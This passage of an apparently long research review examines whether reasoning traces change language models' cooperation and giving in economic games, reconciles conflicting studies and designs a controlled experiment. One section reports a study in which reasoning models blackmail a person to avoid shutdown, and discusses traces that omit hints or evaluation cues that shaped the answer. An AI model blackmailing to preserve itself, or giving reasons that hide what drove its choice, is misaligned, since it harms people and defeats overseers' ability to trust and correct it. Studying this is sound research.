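| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.172 → 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.384 → 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.717 → 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.305 → −1.141 |

Reasoning made all four models more consistent, though Gemma's consistency barely increased. It lowered risk aversion in two models and raised it in the other two, so there is no sign of a general shift in preferences. Position bias grew in all four, and Qwen's switched to favoring the second option.

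Greater consistency doesn't fully explain the growth in position bias. Dividing the bias by the consistency gives its value in percentage points of expected return. For Llama, being listed first was worth about 4.5 points without reasoning and 14.4 with it, while for Gemma the value rose from 2.9 to 8.2. The bias matters most when the options are close. In the tests without reasoning, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better in every respect, but it did in 42 per cent of comparisons between portfolios that the model should have valued equally.

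These results come from four small models choosing investments, so the numbers don't carry over to the public goods game. They do show that reasoning can change how reliably a model chooses, and how much the layout affects its choice, without shifting its preferences in a consistent direction. Liu and colleagues also report, for repeated games, that results varied much more between runs without a reasoning trace than between runs with one. In one game, Llama-4-Scout-17B averaged 66.6 per cent cooperation over three runs with a standard deviation of 46.9 points, so it cooperated almost always in two runs and almost never in the third.

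### Does the stated reason cause the choice?

A model may end its trace with "I should maximize my own points, so I choose Option B" without that reasoning having caused its choice. The payoffs in the prompt could both lead the model to choose Option B and make it likely to write that sentence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the same concern about moral justifications, which can be fluent without having any causal connection to a model's answer.

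Researchers test for a causal connection by intervening on the trace:

- They edit a statement and let the model continue from there.
- They transplant a trace, or part of one, into a different prompt.
- They delete everything from a given sentence onwards and have the model write the rest again many times, which is known as resampling.
- They cut the trace short and ask for the answer.

An edit to a model's reasoning can change its choice even when the meaning stays the same, so the experiment needs a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses one edit that changes an intermediate value in a calculation and a placebo edit that changes only the wording. In a public goods game, a researcher could change "I get 50 points back" to "I get 150 points back" in one version and only rephrase it in another. If the first edit changes the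 choice and the second doesn't, the model is probably using the number.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and resampled 100 times from each sentence. The models' decisions were almost the same without statements that look like plain evidence of a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were also the easiest to remove. Their average effect was a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two options near 50 per cent, a divergence of 0.002 would be a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

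Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are mostly rationalizations. But their result concerns those statements, and a model could still act to preserve itself without writing them. To test the motive, researchers would have to remove the threat of shutdown from the prompt and see whether the blackmail stopped.

The effect of editing a trace also depended heavily on how the new sentence was produced. Sentences discouraging blackmail had almost no effect when they were written by hand or copied from other traces. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced through resampling had much larger effects, and for some targets blackmail disappeared. Models often ignored or quickly contradicted inserted text that didn't fit what they had written so far. An edit that doesn't change the model's choice is therefore weak evidence that the trace doesn't affect that choice.

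Replacing a whole trace can have more influence. *MoReBench* (2025) recorded which actions models chose in moral dilemmas after their own reasoning, then gave them traces written by human experts that argued for the same action or the opposite one. The content of these traces could change the choice, and the study concludes that traces are moderately faithful in this setting. This shows that models can follow reasons in a trace, but not whether the reasons they write themselves explain the choices they make without a replacement.

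A trace can also leave out something that influences every part of it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They picked traces that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint and transplanted them, a sentence at a time, into the same question with no hint. The more of the trace they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump, because the hint had biased many small steps. A framing cue such as "game" could bias a trace in the same way without being mentioned, so a researcher who searched the traces for that word would miss its influence.

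*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* compared stated reasons with choices on a larger scale. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models studied, checked whether each response mentioned the factor the researchers had varied, such as reputation. For GLM 5.3, whose full traces were available, most of the change in behaviour came from responses that mentioned the factor, with exceptions such as its unexplained treatment of one kind of counterparty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, several changes in behaviour came with almost no mention of the factor. OpenAI provides only summaries of that model's reasoning, so the summaries may have left out mentions that were in the full traces.

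In one condition of the same study, the prompt stated outright that the models were in an evaluation. GLM 5.3 mentioned this in 46 per cent of its responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 29 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. All three were given this information, so a response that doesn't mention it can't show that the model ignored it.

### When a choice needs a long calculation

Some traces arguably deserve to be taken more seriously. If a decision needs more arithmetic than a model can do before it starts writing, the model has to work it out in the text, so the result depends on what it writes. In Khaleti and colleagues' experiment, models chose better bids after writing out the expected profits, though their answers sometimes departed from their own figures. A trace from a long repeated game with punishment could show what a model expected others to do and whether it understood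 the payoffs. That would help rule out pessimism about the other players or a misread rule as the reason for a selfish choice.

It would be less informative about what the model values. The one-shot public goods game takes very little arithmetic, and a model could easily lean towards an answer before it writes anything. Even in a longer calculation, the model's decision to count only its own points may take a single line, as in the last step of GPT-4o's five-step example.

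Resampling could test whether that line affects the choice. A researcher would keep the first four steps, have GPT-4o write the fifth many times, and compare its choices when it writes that it is aiming for its own points with its choices when it writes that it is aiming for the group's total. If the choice changes with the stated aim, the aim probably matters. If GPT-4o keeps its points even after writing that it wants the best result for the group, its stated reason is a poor guide to why it made that choice.

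## Why do prompting studies and model comparisons disagree?

Two studies can report opposite effects of reasoning without either having made a mistake. The cooperation rates in this example are invented.

| | No trace (%) | Trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 90 | 95 |
| Reasoning-trained weights | 40 | 50 |

A prompting study compares cooperation levels of 90 and 95 and reports that reasoning raises cooperation by 5 points. A thinking-switch study compares 40 with 50 and reports a rise of 10 points. A study of the model pair compares 90 with 50 and reports a fall of 40 points.

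All three figures are correct. The 40-point fall combines a 50-point loss from training with a 10-point gain from the trace. A developer who blamed the trace for the fall might turn it off, which would lower cooperation further, from 50 to 40 per cent.

One could also start from the prompted ordinary model, which gives a 5-point gain from the trace and a 45-point loss from training. Training causes a loss of 50 points without a trace and 45 with one, so its effect depends on whether there is a trace.

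In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Celso de Melo and colleagues tested models in a harmony game, where cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. Three older models without extended reasoning cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while three newer reasoning models always did. When the researchers set the newer models' thinking to its minimum, those models still cooperated throughout 53 of 54 runs. Reducing the thinking therefore removed almost none of the roughly 40-point gap between the generations. Minimal thinking is not the same as none, but most of the improvement probably came from training.

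### Gemini 2.0 Flash at 96 per cent and at 8

Studies sometimes disagree about how a model behaves even without added reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study. In Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, it cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time across ten cooperation games. De Melo and colleagues tested it in a prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners, where its average cooperation rate was between GPT-4o's 43 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57 per cent.

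| Study | Rounds | Partner | Options | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | One, future uncertain | Another participant, nothing known | Option A (give), Option B (keep) | 96 |
| De Melo and colleagues | 20 | Scripted, generous or exploitative | Project green, project blue | 43 to 57 |
| Affonso | Mostly ten, announced | Other models, itself, fixed strategies | Random neutral letters | 8.3 |

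The mix of games can't explain the low figure. Four of Affonso's ten games are prisoner's dilemmas, and these had more fixed opponents than the rest, so they should make up at least 40 per cent of the trials. Even if Gemini had never cooperated in the other six games, it could have cooperated in at most about 21 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma trials.

Uncooperative opponents can't explain Gemini's low cooperation rate either. The model cooperated in 12.8 per cent of first rounds, before its opponent had made any moves, and in 12.5 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated.

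A known last round gives a player who wants points a reason to defect, and Gemini cooperated only 1 per cent of the time in Affonso's tenth and final round. De Melo and colleagues' models apparently also knew when the game would end, since one model's explanation gives the number of rounds remaining. Yet Gemini cooperated with generous partners in 257 of 351 final rounds, or 73 per cent. The payoffs were also nearly the same, since de Melo and colleagues' matrix is Affonso's standard one with 2 points added to every outcome, which leaves the gain from defecting unchanged.

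The disagreement could still come from the wording, the system prompt, the model version or whatever Gemini wrote before it chose. Li and Shirado's prompt describes one option as giving points to a partner and the other as keeping them "for yourself". Affonso's prompt lists payoffs for pairs of letters without describing either act. This difference resembles the change from a story to a bare payoff table that made most of Cobben and colleagues' models defect. Neutral names can't be the whole explanation, because de Melo and colleagues also named the options neutrally, as coloured projects. But in their prompts they called the task an investment game, described the partner's reputation and asked for a forecast of the partner's next move.

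The system prompts also differed. Li and Shirado told the model it was taking part in a study, while Affonso used no system prompt.

Gemini may also have reasoned in one study and not in the other. Affonso collected visible reasons from all the models, including those that aren't reasoning models, whereas de Melo and colleagues asked for no explanations in their main runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash. If Gemini usually reasoned before choosing in Affonso's games, its 8.3 per cent is a rate with explicit reasoning, comparable to the 3 per cent that Li and Shirado found for the reasoning version, Flash-Thinking. Those two studies would then agree. Affonso has published the replies, so a researcher could check how often Gemini gave reasons before its choice.

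No feature of Affonso's design lowers cooperation in every model. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 of 100 public goods games in Li and Shirado's study, but 31 per cent of the time in Affonso's. Gemini was far more cooperative than V3 in Li and Shirado's study and far less cooperative than V3 in Affonso's.

Such reversals are less surprising given an experiment by Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote many versions of seven economic tasks, changing the presentation but not the payoffs, and used a model's choices under some versions to predict its choices under another. These predictions were often worse than predictions based on choices under the new version itself. Step-by-step prompting helped on average, though not in every case, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent across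 wordings. If that holds generally, rewording a task will change the ordinary model's choices more than the reasoning model's, and the gap between them will change even if reasoning has the same effect under both wordings.

### The opponent can decide which model looks cooperative

R1 and V3 are the only pair of models that both studies tested. R1 cooperated less than V3 in all three of Li and Shirado's cooperation games, but 5.6 points more in Affonso's.

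The order depends on the opponents, because R1's choices varied less with the opponent's previous move. If the opponent cooperated in a share *q* of previous rounds, Affonso's rates after cooperation and after defection give expected cooperation rates of

$$C_{V3} = 54.8\,q + 8.8\,(1-q)$$

$$C_{R1} = 50.7\,q + 22.8\,(1-q)$$

They are equal when *q* is 14.0/18.1, or about 77 per cent. V3 looks more cooperative only against opponents who cooperate more often than that.

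| Opponent cooperated in previous rounds (%) | V3 (%) | R1 (%) | R1 minus V3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 22.8 | +14.0 |
| 25 | 20.3 | 29.8 | +9.5 |
| 50 | 31.8 | 36.8 | +5.0 |
| 75 | 43.3 | 43.7 | +0.4 |
| 100 | 54.8 | 50.7 | −4.1 |

In the data, V3's opponents had cooperated in 46 per cent of previous rounds and R1's in 53 per cent. At those shares, the formulas give cooperation rates of 29.8 per cent for V3 and 37.5 per cent for R1, close to the reported averages of 31.0 and 36.6. R1's slightly more cooperative opponents account for about 2 percentage points of the calculated gap. Most of the rest comes from R1 cooperating more often after a defection.

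The crossing point is approximate. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 64 to 98 per cent even if the rounds were independent, which rounds in a game are not. The formulas also assume that *q* is fixed, although real opponents respond to what the model does. They can't predict Li and Shirado's results, because a single-round game has no previous move.

De Melo and colleagues also found that results depended on the partner. With generous partners, the newer reasoning models cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for the older models. With exploitative partners, the reasoning models cooperated only 17.7 per cent of the time. The paper gives 33.4 per cent for the older models, but this is probably a misprint, since it repeats another result and doesn't fit the study's averages. The true figure was probably between 18 and 32 per cent, which is at least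 as high as the reasoning models' rate. A researcher who used only generous partners would conclude that the newer models cooperate more often, while one who used only exploitative partners would probably find that they cooperate equally or less often.

### When the comparison arm already reasons

A model comparison measures something different if the ordinary model also writes reasons. Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model for a justification, so their comparison is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) in the earlier notation. With the invented rates above, it would be 50 − 95, a fall of 45 points, compared with 40 in the usual comparison.

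A simple formula shows how much reasoning in the "off" arm can shrink a thinking-switch result. Suppose the model reasons visibly in a share *s* of its replies with thinking off, and this has the same effect on its choices as a hidden block. If *E* is the true effect of reasoning, the study will measure

$$E_{\text{measured}} = (1-s)\,E$$

Affonso's models wrote usable reasons for about two in three decisions on average. At that share, the true effect would be three times the measured one. Given their margins of error, the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with falls of at most about 5 or 6 percentage points. Tripling those limits gives at most 16 or 17 points, still far smaller than the drop from 100 per cent to zero that Li and Shirado found for Qwen3-30B.

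But two in three is an average over 25 models, and Haiku's own rate may differ. If Haiku gave reasons in 95 per cent of its decisions with thinking off, the true effect would be 20 times the measured one, and the data would be consistent with almost any effect. A near-zero difference between thinking on and thinking off is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model reasoned with thinking off.

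Asking only some of the models for reasons also confounds a comparison. De Melo and colleagues asked the reasoning models to explain every decision, but did not ask the older models to do so in the main runs because explaining a choice can change it. The two generations they compared therefore differed in training, extended thinking and whether they had to explain their choices.

### Rates close to 0 or 100 per cent

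V3 almost never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, so R1's cooperation rate of zero is weak evidence that reasoning made any difference in that game. Expressing the difference as a 100 per cent fall would make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

A small drop in a rate near 100 per cent can reflect a substantial effect. When Li and Shirado turned on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 99 to 93 per cent. Its odds of contributing fell by a factor of about 7.5, from 99 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The same factor would take a model from 50 per cent to 12. This factor is very uncertain because Claude kept its points only once in 100 trials with thinking off, but the fall of 6 percentage points doesn't prove that thinking barely affected it.

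*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a clearer case. In the first round of a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o never defected, with or without a reasoning step. When the researchers flipped the payoffs, it defected 35 per cent of the time with the reasoning step and 70 per cent without. A test with only the standard payoffs would not have shown this difference of 35 percentage points.

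In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four ordinary models play 50 rounds against each other. The prompt asked for an action alone, for step-by-step reasoning first, or for private reasoning first. They report how far play was from mutual defection, from 0 if both copies always defected to 2 if both always cooperated. Half that distance is the cooperation rate if both copies cooperated equally often.

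| Model | Action only (%) | Step by step (%) | Private reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 22 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 15 | 67 |

A researcher who tested only Llama-3-8B would report that step-by-step reasoning has no effect and that private reasoning makes a model more cooperative. Tests on the three larger models would give the opposite result. Part of this contrast comes from the models' different starting rates of cooperation. Making choices less predictable would raise a rate of 2 per cent and lower a rate of 100 per cent, but it can't explain why Llama-3-70B's rate fell well past the middle to zero.

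The larger models cooperated every time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not every time when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave the actions neutral labels. Two prompting studies of the same model could therefore find very different effects because one used labels that kept the starting cooperation rate at 100 per cent and the other did not.

### Different prompts supply different reasons

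The last table also shows that two ways of asking a model to reason can produce different choices. Qwen2.5-72B cooperated about 15 per cent of the time when it reasoned step by step and about 67 per cent when it reasoned privately. The results with private reasoning varied a lot between runs, so the exact difference is uncertain, but asking a model to reason first is clearly not a single treatment.

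GPT-4o's cooperation rate varied even more. It contributed in about a third of Li and Shirado's public goods games when it had to list its reasoning steps. After a reasoning step in the repeated prisoner's dilemma of *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, it cooperated in every first round. The games differed, and so did the model's written reasoning. In Li and Shirado's example, GPT-4o's last step was to maximize its self-interest. In the repeated game, it recognized an iterated prisoner's dilemma without being told the game's name, and cooperated for that reason.

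Both are textbook arguments, one for a single round and the other for repeated play. When the researchers flipped the payoffs, GPT-4o's reasoning often still led it to "cooperate", apparently because it relied on its memory of the game. Reasoning can therefore strengthen a familiar answer even when the payoffs in the prompt no longer favor it.

Some prompts go further and state part of the argument. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told their models that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so a model that defected after reasoning might have been repeating the prompt. The results didn't change when they removed the statement, so it probably mattered little in their case. Few prompting studies include such a check.

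Reasoning had opposite effects in Yuan and colleagues' honesty dilemmas and Li and Shirado's public goods game, perhaps also because the prompts drew attention to different considerations.

### How strong is the case for a general effect?

Li and Shirado's dictator game is the best evidence that reasoning makes models keep more. In all five model families, the reasoning version gave less than the non-reasoning version, by between 8 and 40 points out of 100. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all five reasoning versions would give less only about 3 per cent of the time.

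Neither pessimism about the partner nor a preference for an option label can explain these falls. The ordinary versions gave between 41 and 50 points on average, which left room for a change in either direction. The two versions of Claude, and probably of Qwen, differed only by a switch, so differences between products can't explain every fall. The main weakness is that all five results come from one prompt, which calls the task a game. If that wording tends to bring out selfish arguments, it would affect all five families.

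Some support comes from decisions that involve nobody else. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models across several families and sizes followed the axioms of rational choice more consistently with thinking enabled. When the prompt set no goal, the thinking models also tended to choose whichever option, a gamble or a sure payment, had the higher expected value. A model that treats points this way might give fewer of them away. But these choices can't show what a model would do when its gain conflicts with someone else's.

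Affonso's 2026 comparison of models with thinking on and off is the strongest evidence against a general effect of reasoning. Turning thinking on hardly changed cooperation for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither model's cooperation rate was near 0 or 100 per cent, so the rates could have risen or fallen. The main doubt is how much the models reasoned with thinking off.

Prompting studies and model comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because Affonso's cooperation rate leaves out the dictator game. Most of the games it covers last ten rounds, and a player who cooperates early may earn more later. Reasoning could make a model less likely to give when giving has no apparent benefit to it, but have little effect when cooperation might benefit it. Results from Liu and colleagues' repeated games fit this explanation, since a reasoning prompt sharply lowered cooperation when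 models were shown no past rounds but hardly changed it when they were shown two.

The two Claude results don't conflict. Haiku's change was small, but its margin of error was nearly 5 points, so the true effect could be similar to the falls of 4 and 6 points that Li and Shirado found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game.

For V3 and R1, these causes explain only part of the disagreement. The floor effect explains why the prisoner's dilemma showed so little, and R1's response to defection explains why R1 came out ahead in Affonso's games. Neither explains why R1 gave 21 points less than V3 in the dictator game, or why it never contributed in a public goods game where V3 contributed 23 times. The difference between single and repeated play might explain these results, but this would have to be tested on the same versions of both models.

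The difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash's rates of 96 and 8 per cent remains unexplained. The most likely causes are the wording and the amount of visible reasoning, but their effects can't be separated using the published results.

The result for Qwen3-30B is the hardest to reconcile with the view that reasoning has little effect. When Li and Shirado turned on its thinking, they found a fall too large to be explained by any plausible amount of reasoning in the thinking-off arm, error in reading the answers or change of opponent. Affonso didn't test Qwen3-30B, so his near-zero results for Claude and Gemini don't contradict this finding, but they make it unlikely that every model would respond to a thinking switch as Qwen did.

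## Which experiment would separate the causes?

A single experiment could separate most of these causes by varying them independently in models whose training is public. A two-option dictator game would work well, in which the model either keeps *c* points or gives them up so that another player gains 100. Pessimism about the other player can't explain a choice to keep the points, because that player makes no decision.

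### Two models from one base

The experiment needs an ordinary model and a reasoning-trained model that started from the same base model. The best public candidates are in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training with their paper, *Olmo 3*. They made both a Think model, which writes long reasoning traces, and an Instruct model, which answers directly, from one 7-billion-parameter base. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning.

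The two branches differ in more than reasoning. Instruct's data include examples of tool use, and its preference data favour short replies. Instruct also inherits reasoning training, because its SFT stage starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, as Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* Ettinger and colleagues found that starting there raised an Instruct checkpoint's average on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Even the base model's training data included thinking traces late in training.

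Instruct loses most of the visible habits again. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports self-correction in 34.5 per cent of the Think-SFT checkpoint's answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, and in 1.0 per cent of Instruct-SFT's. But a tendency to keep points could remain in the weights after the model stops writing "wait".

What the developer rewards may matter more than whether the model learns to reason. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints helped with harmful requests. On one benchmark, the final Think model helped 7.6 per cent of the time and the final Instruct model 3.9 per cent. The researchers don't attribute the gap to reasoning, because the branches differ in data and objectives. Five other checkpoints were trained with reinforcement learning directly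 from the base model, which helped 39.0 per cent of the time. Among these five, the one rewarded for following instructions helped 10.3 per cent of the time, the one trained on mathematics 35.1 per cent, and the one trained on a general mix 55.7 per cent.

A cleaner comparison would require training a new pair of models. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* used 6,000 prompts to teach models a thinking format, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a simulated trace and a final response for each prompt. A researcher could fine-tune the Olmo base on such data twice, once with the traces and once without them, and then train both models on the same mathematics problems with the same rewards. Both models would see the same prompts and example answers, so any difference in giving would come from having learned to write a trace first. The result would apply to small models and this kind of training,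 and might not carry over to o1.

The public checkpoints would still help identify the training stage at which a change occurred. Instruct-SFT continues from Think-SFT, so if giving fell between the base model and Think-SFT and then recovered in Instruct-SFT, that would show that further fine-tuning can undo whatever the reasoning data did.

### Filling the four cells

Testing each set of weights with and without a trace gives the four cells of Y(*w*, *t*). Two are easy to measure, because the ordinary model already answers without a trace and the trained model already writes one.

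To get the trained model's choice without a reasoning trace, the researcher starts its reply with an empty reasoning block and asks for the answer. The researcher lets the model produce only the choice, because it might otherwise reason in the visible answer.

An empty thinking block removes the trace, but it also has other effects. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B activates many more attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, when thinking is off. Olmo's Think model has no thinking switch, so an empty block may be unfamiliar to it and produce odd choices. Repeating this cell with a block that contains only "I am ready to answer" would show how much the result depends on the block being empty.

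To get the ordinary model's trace, the researcher can start the reply with "Let me think about this" and let the model continue until it finishes. The opening shouldn't prescribe steps or a goal. Ideally the prompt stays the same with and without a trace, because a request to reason can change the choice by itself. Ge and colleagues saw a similar effect in choices between gambles. Most models came closer to maximizing expected payoff when asked for "A" or "B" plus a one-sentence explanation than when asked for the letter alone. A model following that instruction would write the letter first, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it. If the ordinary model won't reason without being asked, the experiment needs an extra arm with the request but no trace.

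Yuan and colleagues nearly filled all four cells for honesty. Besides the ordinary models, they tested the reasoning-trained variants of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, both answering at once and answering after reasoning. Nobody seems to have run the same test on sharing points with the controls described below.

### Length and content

If a trace lowers giving, its arguments may be the cause, or the model may choose differently after several hundred more tokens regardless of their content. A filler control replaces the trace with meaningless text. *Think Fast* (2026) used the numbers from 1 to *N*, with *N* between 10 and 1,000, because a counting sequence contains no information about the question and is identical for every question. It also tried repeating the question. One extra copy improved performance slightly, and further copies, up to 50, produced no additional improvement.

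The experiment needs several kinds of filler, because a researcher who used only one could mistake an effect specific to that kind for an effect of length. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared 17 kinds and found that their effects on multiplication varied widely. Given ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 per cent of four-digit multiplications right. Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours brought accuracy down to almost zero.

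Irrelevant reasoning resembles a real trace more closely, since it consists of ordinary sentences. Working through a sum might make the model more likely to treat the next choice as a calculation, so some of these texts should contain arithmetic and others something different, such as a plan for a garden. Each text should have as many tokens as the trace the same model wrote for that prompt. Asking the model for a longer or shorter trace is a poor substitute because such requests change which traces it writes as well as their length, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) notes.

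Training may change what a model writes or how it responds to the same text. The four cells mix these two effects together, and the content control separates them by giving both models the same traces. These invented rates of giving show how.

| | Reads the ordinary model's traces (%) | Reads the trained model's traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 80 | 50 |
| Trained weights | 75 | 40 |

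With their own traces, the ordinary model gives 80 per cent of the time and the trained model gives 40 per cent of the time. The ordinary model drops to 50 per cent when given the trained model's traces, so the text accounts for 30 of the 40 points. The remaining 10 come from how the weights respond to that text. A developer who saw this result could work on what the model writes, for instance by rewarding traces in which it considers the other player.

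A complete trace may state the decision, which the receiving model can copy. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that testing only complete traces can overstate how much reasoning has passed from one model to another. The researcher should therefore cut each trace before the first sentence that states a choice, and also test earlier cuts.

Inserted text can change what a model does. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that outputs changed after researchers placed hints inside the reasoning blocks of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, with 100 samples for each of 50 queries. But models often ignored inserted sentences in experiments by Macar and colleagues. If another model's trace has little effect, the receiving model may therefore have disregarded it because the text was not its own.

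Shuffling the words of a trace keeps its length and vocabulary but destroys the argument. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) compared coherent and shuffled rationales in three diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words over several passes. When given a rationale for the opposite answer, the models followed it about 28 percentage points more often if it was coherent than if it was shuffled. In the dictator game, if a shuffled trace still lowered giving, that would suggest that words such as "maximize" were enough to cause the drop.

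### Wording, readout and lost replies

Each prompt needs a game version and a matching story version. The story could be about two research groups, each with its own computing credits. The model's group can give up 40 credits so that the other group gains 100, and nobody else is affected.

Every arm should end the same way. The researcher closes the reasoning block if there is one, adds the same short cue, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels. The labels and their order vary at random. In some trials from every arm, the model should write its answer instead. An effect that appears with only one of these two readouts can't yet count as an effect on the model's choices.

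The token limit should be high enough that the model rarely reaches it before finishing its trace. Ge and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens and calculated choice rates from valid replies only. If Olmo's Think models often hit that limit, the valid replies may have come from the easier choices, which would make those models look more decisive. Latif and colleagues checked for a similar problem when they switched thinking on and off in four sizes of Qwen3. Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points. Among prompts with an answer in both modes, the increase was 1.7 to 9.2 points, so missing answers had little effect on the result.

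The researcher should record refusals as a separate outcome and check, in a separate conversation, that the model understands the payoffs. Dropping failed trials from only one arm would bring back the selection problem, so the researcher should report results with and without the prompts the model misunderstood.

### What the price of giving adds

Varying *c*, the number of points the model gives up, separates greater consistency from a change in how much the model values the other player's points. In this invented example, a model that answers directly is indifferent when *c* is 60. The last two columns show two effects a trace could have.

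| Points given up | Direct answer: gives (%) | Trace lowers the point of indifference to 40 (%) | Trace makes choices three times as consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73 | 50 | 95 |
| 60 | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| 80 | 27 | 12 | 5 |

A study that used only the 80-point price would find that giving falls in both cases. At 40 points, giving falls in one case and rises in the other.

The following logistic regression estimates these effects together. *P* is the probability of giving. *W* is 1 for the trained model, *T* is 1 if the model writes its own trace, and *F* is 1 for the game wording. These three variables are 0 otherwise.

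$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_W W + \beta_T T + \beta_{WT} WT + \beta_F F + \beta_{TF} TF - \gamma c$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | How strongly the ordinary model favours giving in the story, without a trace, if giving costs nothing |
| β_W | Effect of training when neither model writes a trace |
| β_T | Effect of a trace on the ordinary model in the story |
| β_WT | How much the effect of a trace differs in the trained model |
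| β_F | Effect of the game wording without a trace |
| β_TF | How much the effect of a trace differs under the game wording |
| γ | How sharply giving falls as its price rises |

The model is indifferent when the right-hand side is zero. With β₀ = 3 and γ = 0.05, that happens in the reference cell when cooperating means giving up 60 points, so the other player's points count 0.6 as much as the model's own in its choices. If β_T is −1, a trace lowers the indifference point by 1/0.05, or 20 points. A complete analysis would add the interaction of weights with wording and the three-way interaction, and would let γ differ between arms, as it does in the last column of the example. When γ differs, the researcher should compare the indifference points directly, because the β terms alone don't show how far the indifference point has moved.

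The sampling temperature, which controls how random the language model's output is, has to be the same in every arm. Buchanan and Foster show that language models draw their next token by a rule with the same form as this logistic model, with temperature as the scale of the noise. Halving the temperature when the language model picks its answer would therefore double γ, even though the language model itself hadn't changed.

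Parameters are hard to estimate precisely when a language model chooses very consistently. Ge and colleagues fitted a similar statistical model to choices between gambles. They estimated the final Instruct model's decisiveness at 215 for gains and 121 for losses. For the Think model, both estimates reached 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed. The 32-billion-parameter Think model had exactly the same estimates for all four parameters, including risk preference. The two Think models had probably made nearly the same all-or-nothing choices, which don't determine the parameters precisely.

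The same would happen here if a model always gave at 50 points and never at 60. The data would show only that the model was indifferent at some amount between the two and that γ was large. A small pilot can find where each model switches, so that the main experiment can use closely spaced amounts around that point. Amounts at which a model always makes the same choice add almost no information.

### How many prompts and how many runs

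With 100 independent trials per arm and rates near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for a difference is about 14 points either way. The number of trials per arm needed to detect a difference *d* with 80 per cent power, meaning that the experiment would find a real difference of that size four times out of five, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

Here 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent significance level, 0.84 sets the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice at 50 per cent. Estimating an interaction between two causes combines four rates instead of two, so it needs twice as many trials per arm.

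| Effect to detect (points) | Trials per arm, simple difference | Trials per arm, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 196 |
| 10 | 392 | 785 |
| 5 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

These figures assume that every trial is independent, but repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. Repeated runs show very precisely how the model responds to that wording, but do not show how it would respond to another. To draw conclusions about public goods games or sharing in general, the researcher has to sample many prompts, with different stories, names and phrasings, and treat all the runs of one prompt as a cluster.

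Suppose every prompt appears in both arms, and the true effect of a trace varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. With *J* prompts and *m* runs of each per arm, the standard error of the average effect is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{J} + \frac{0.5}{Jm}}$$

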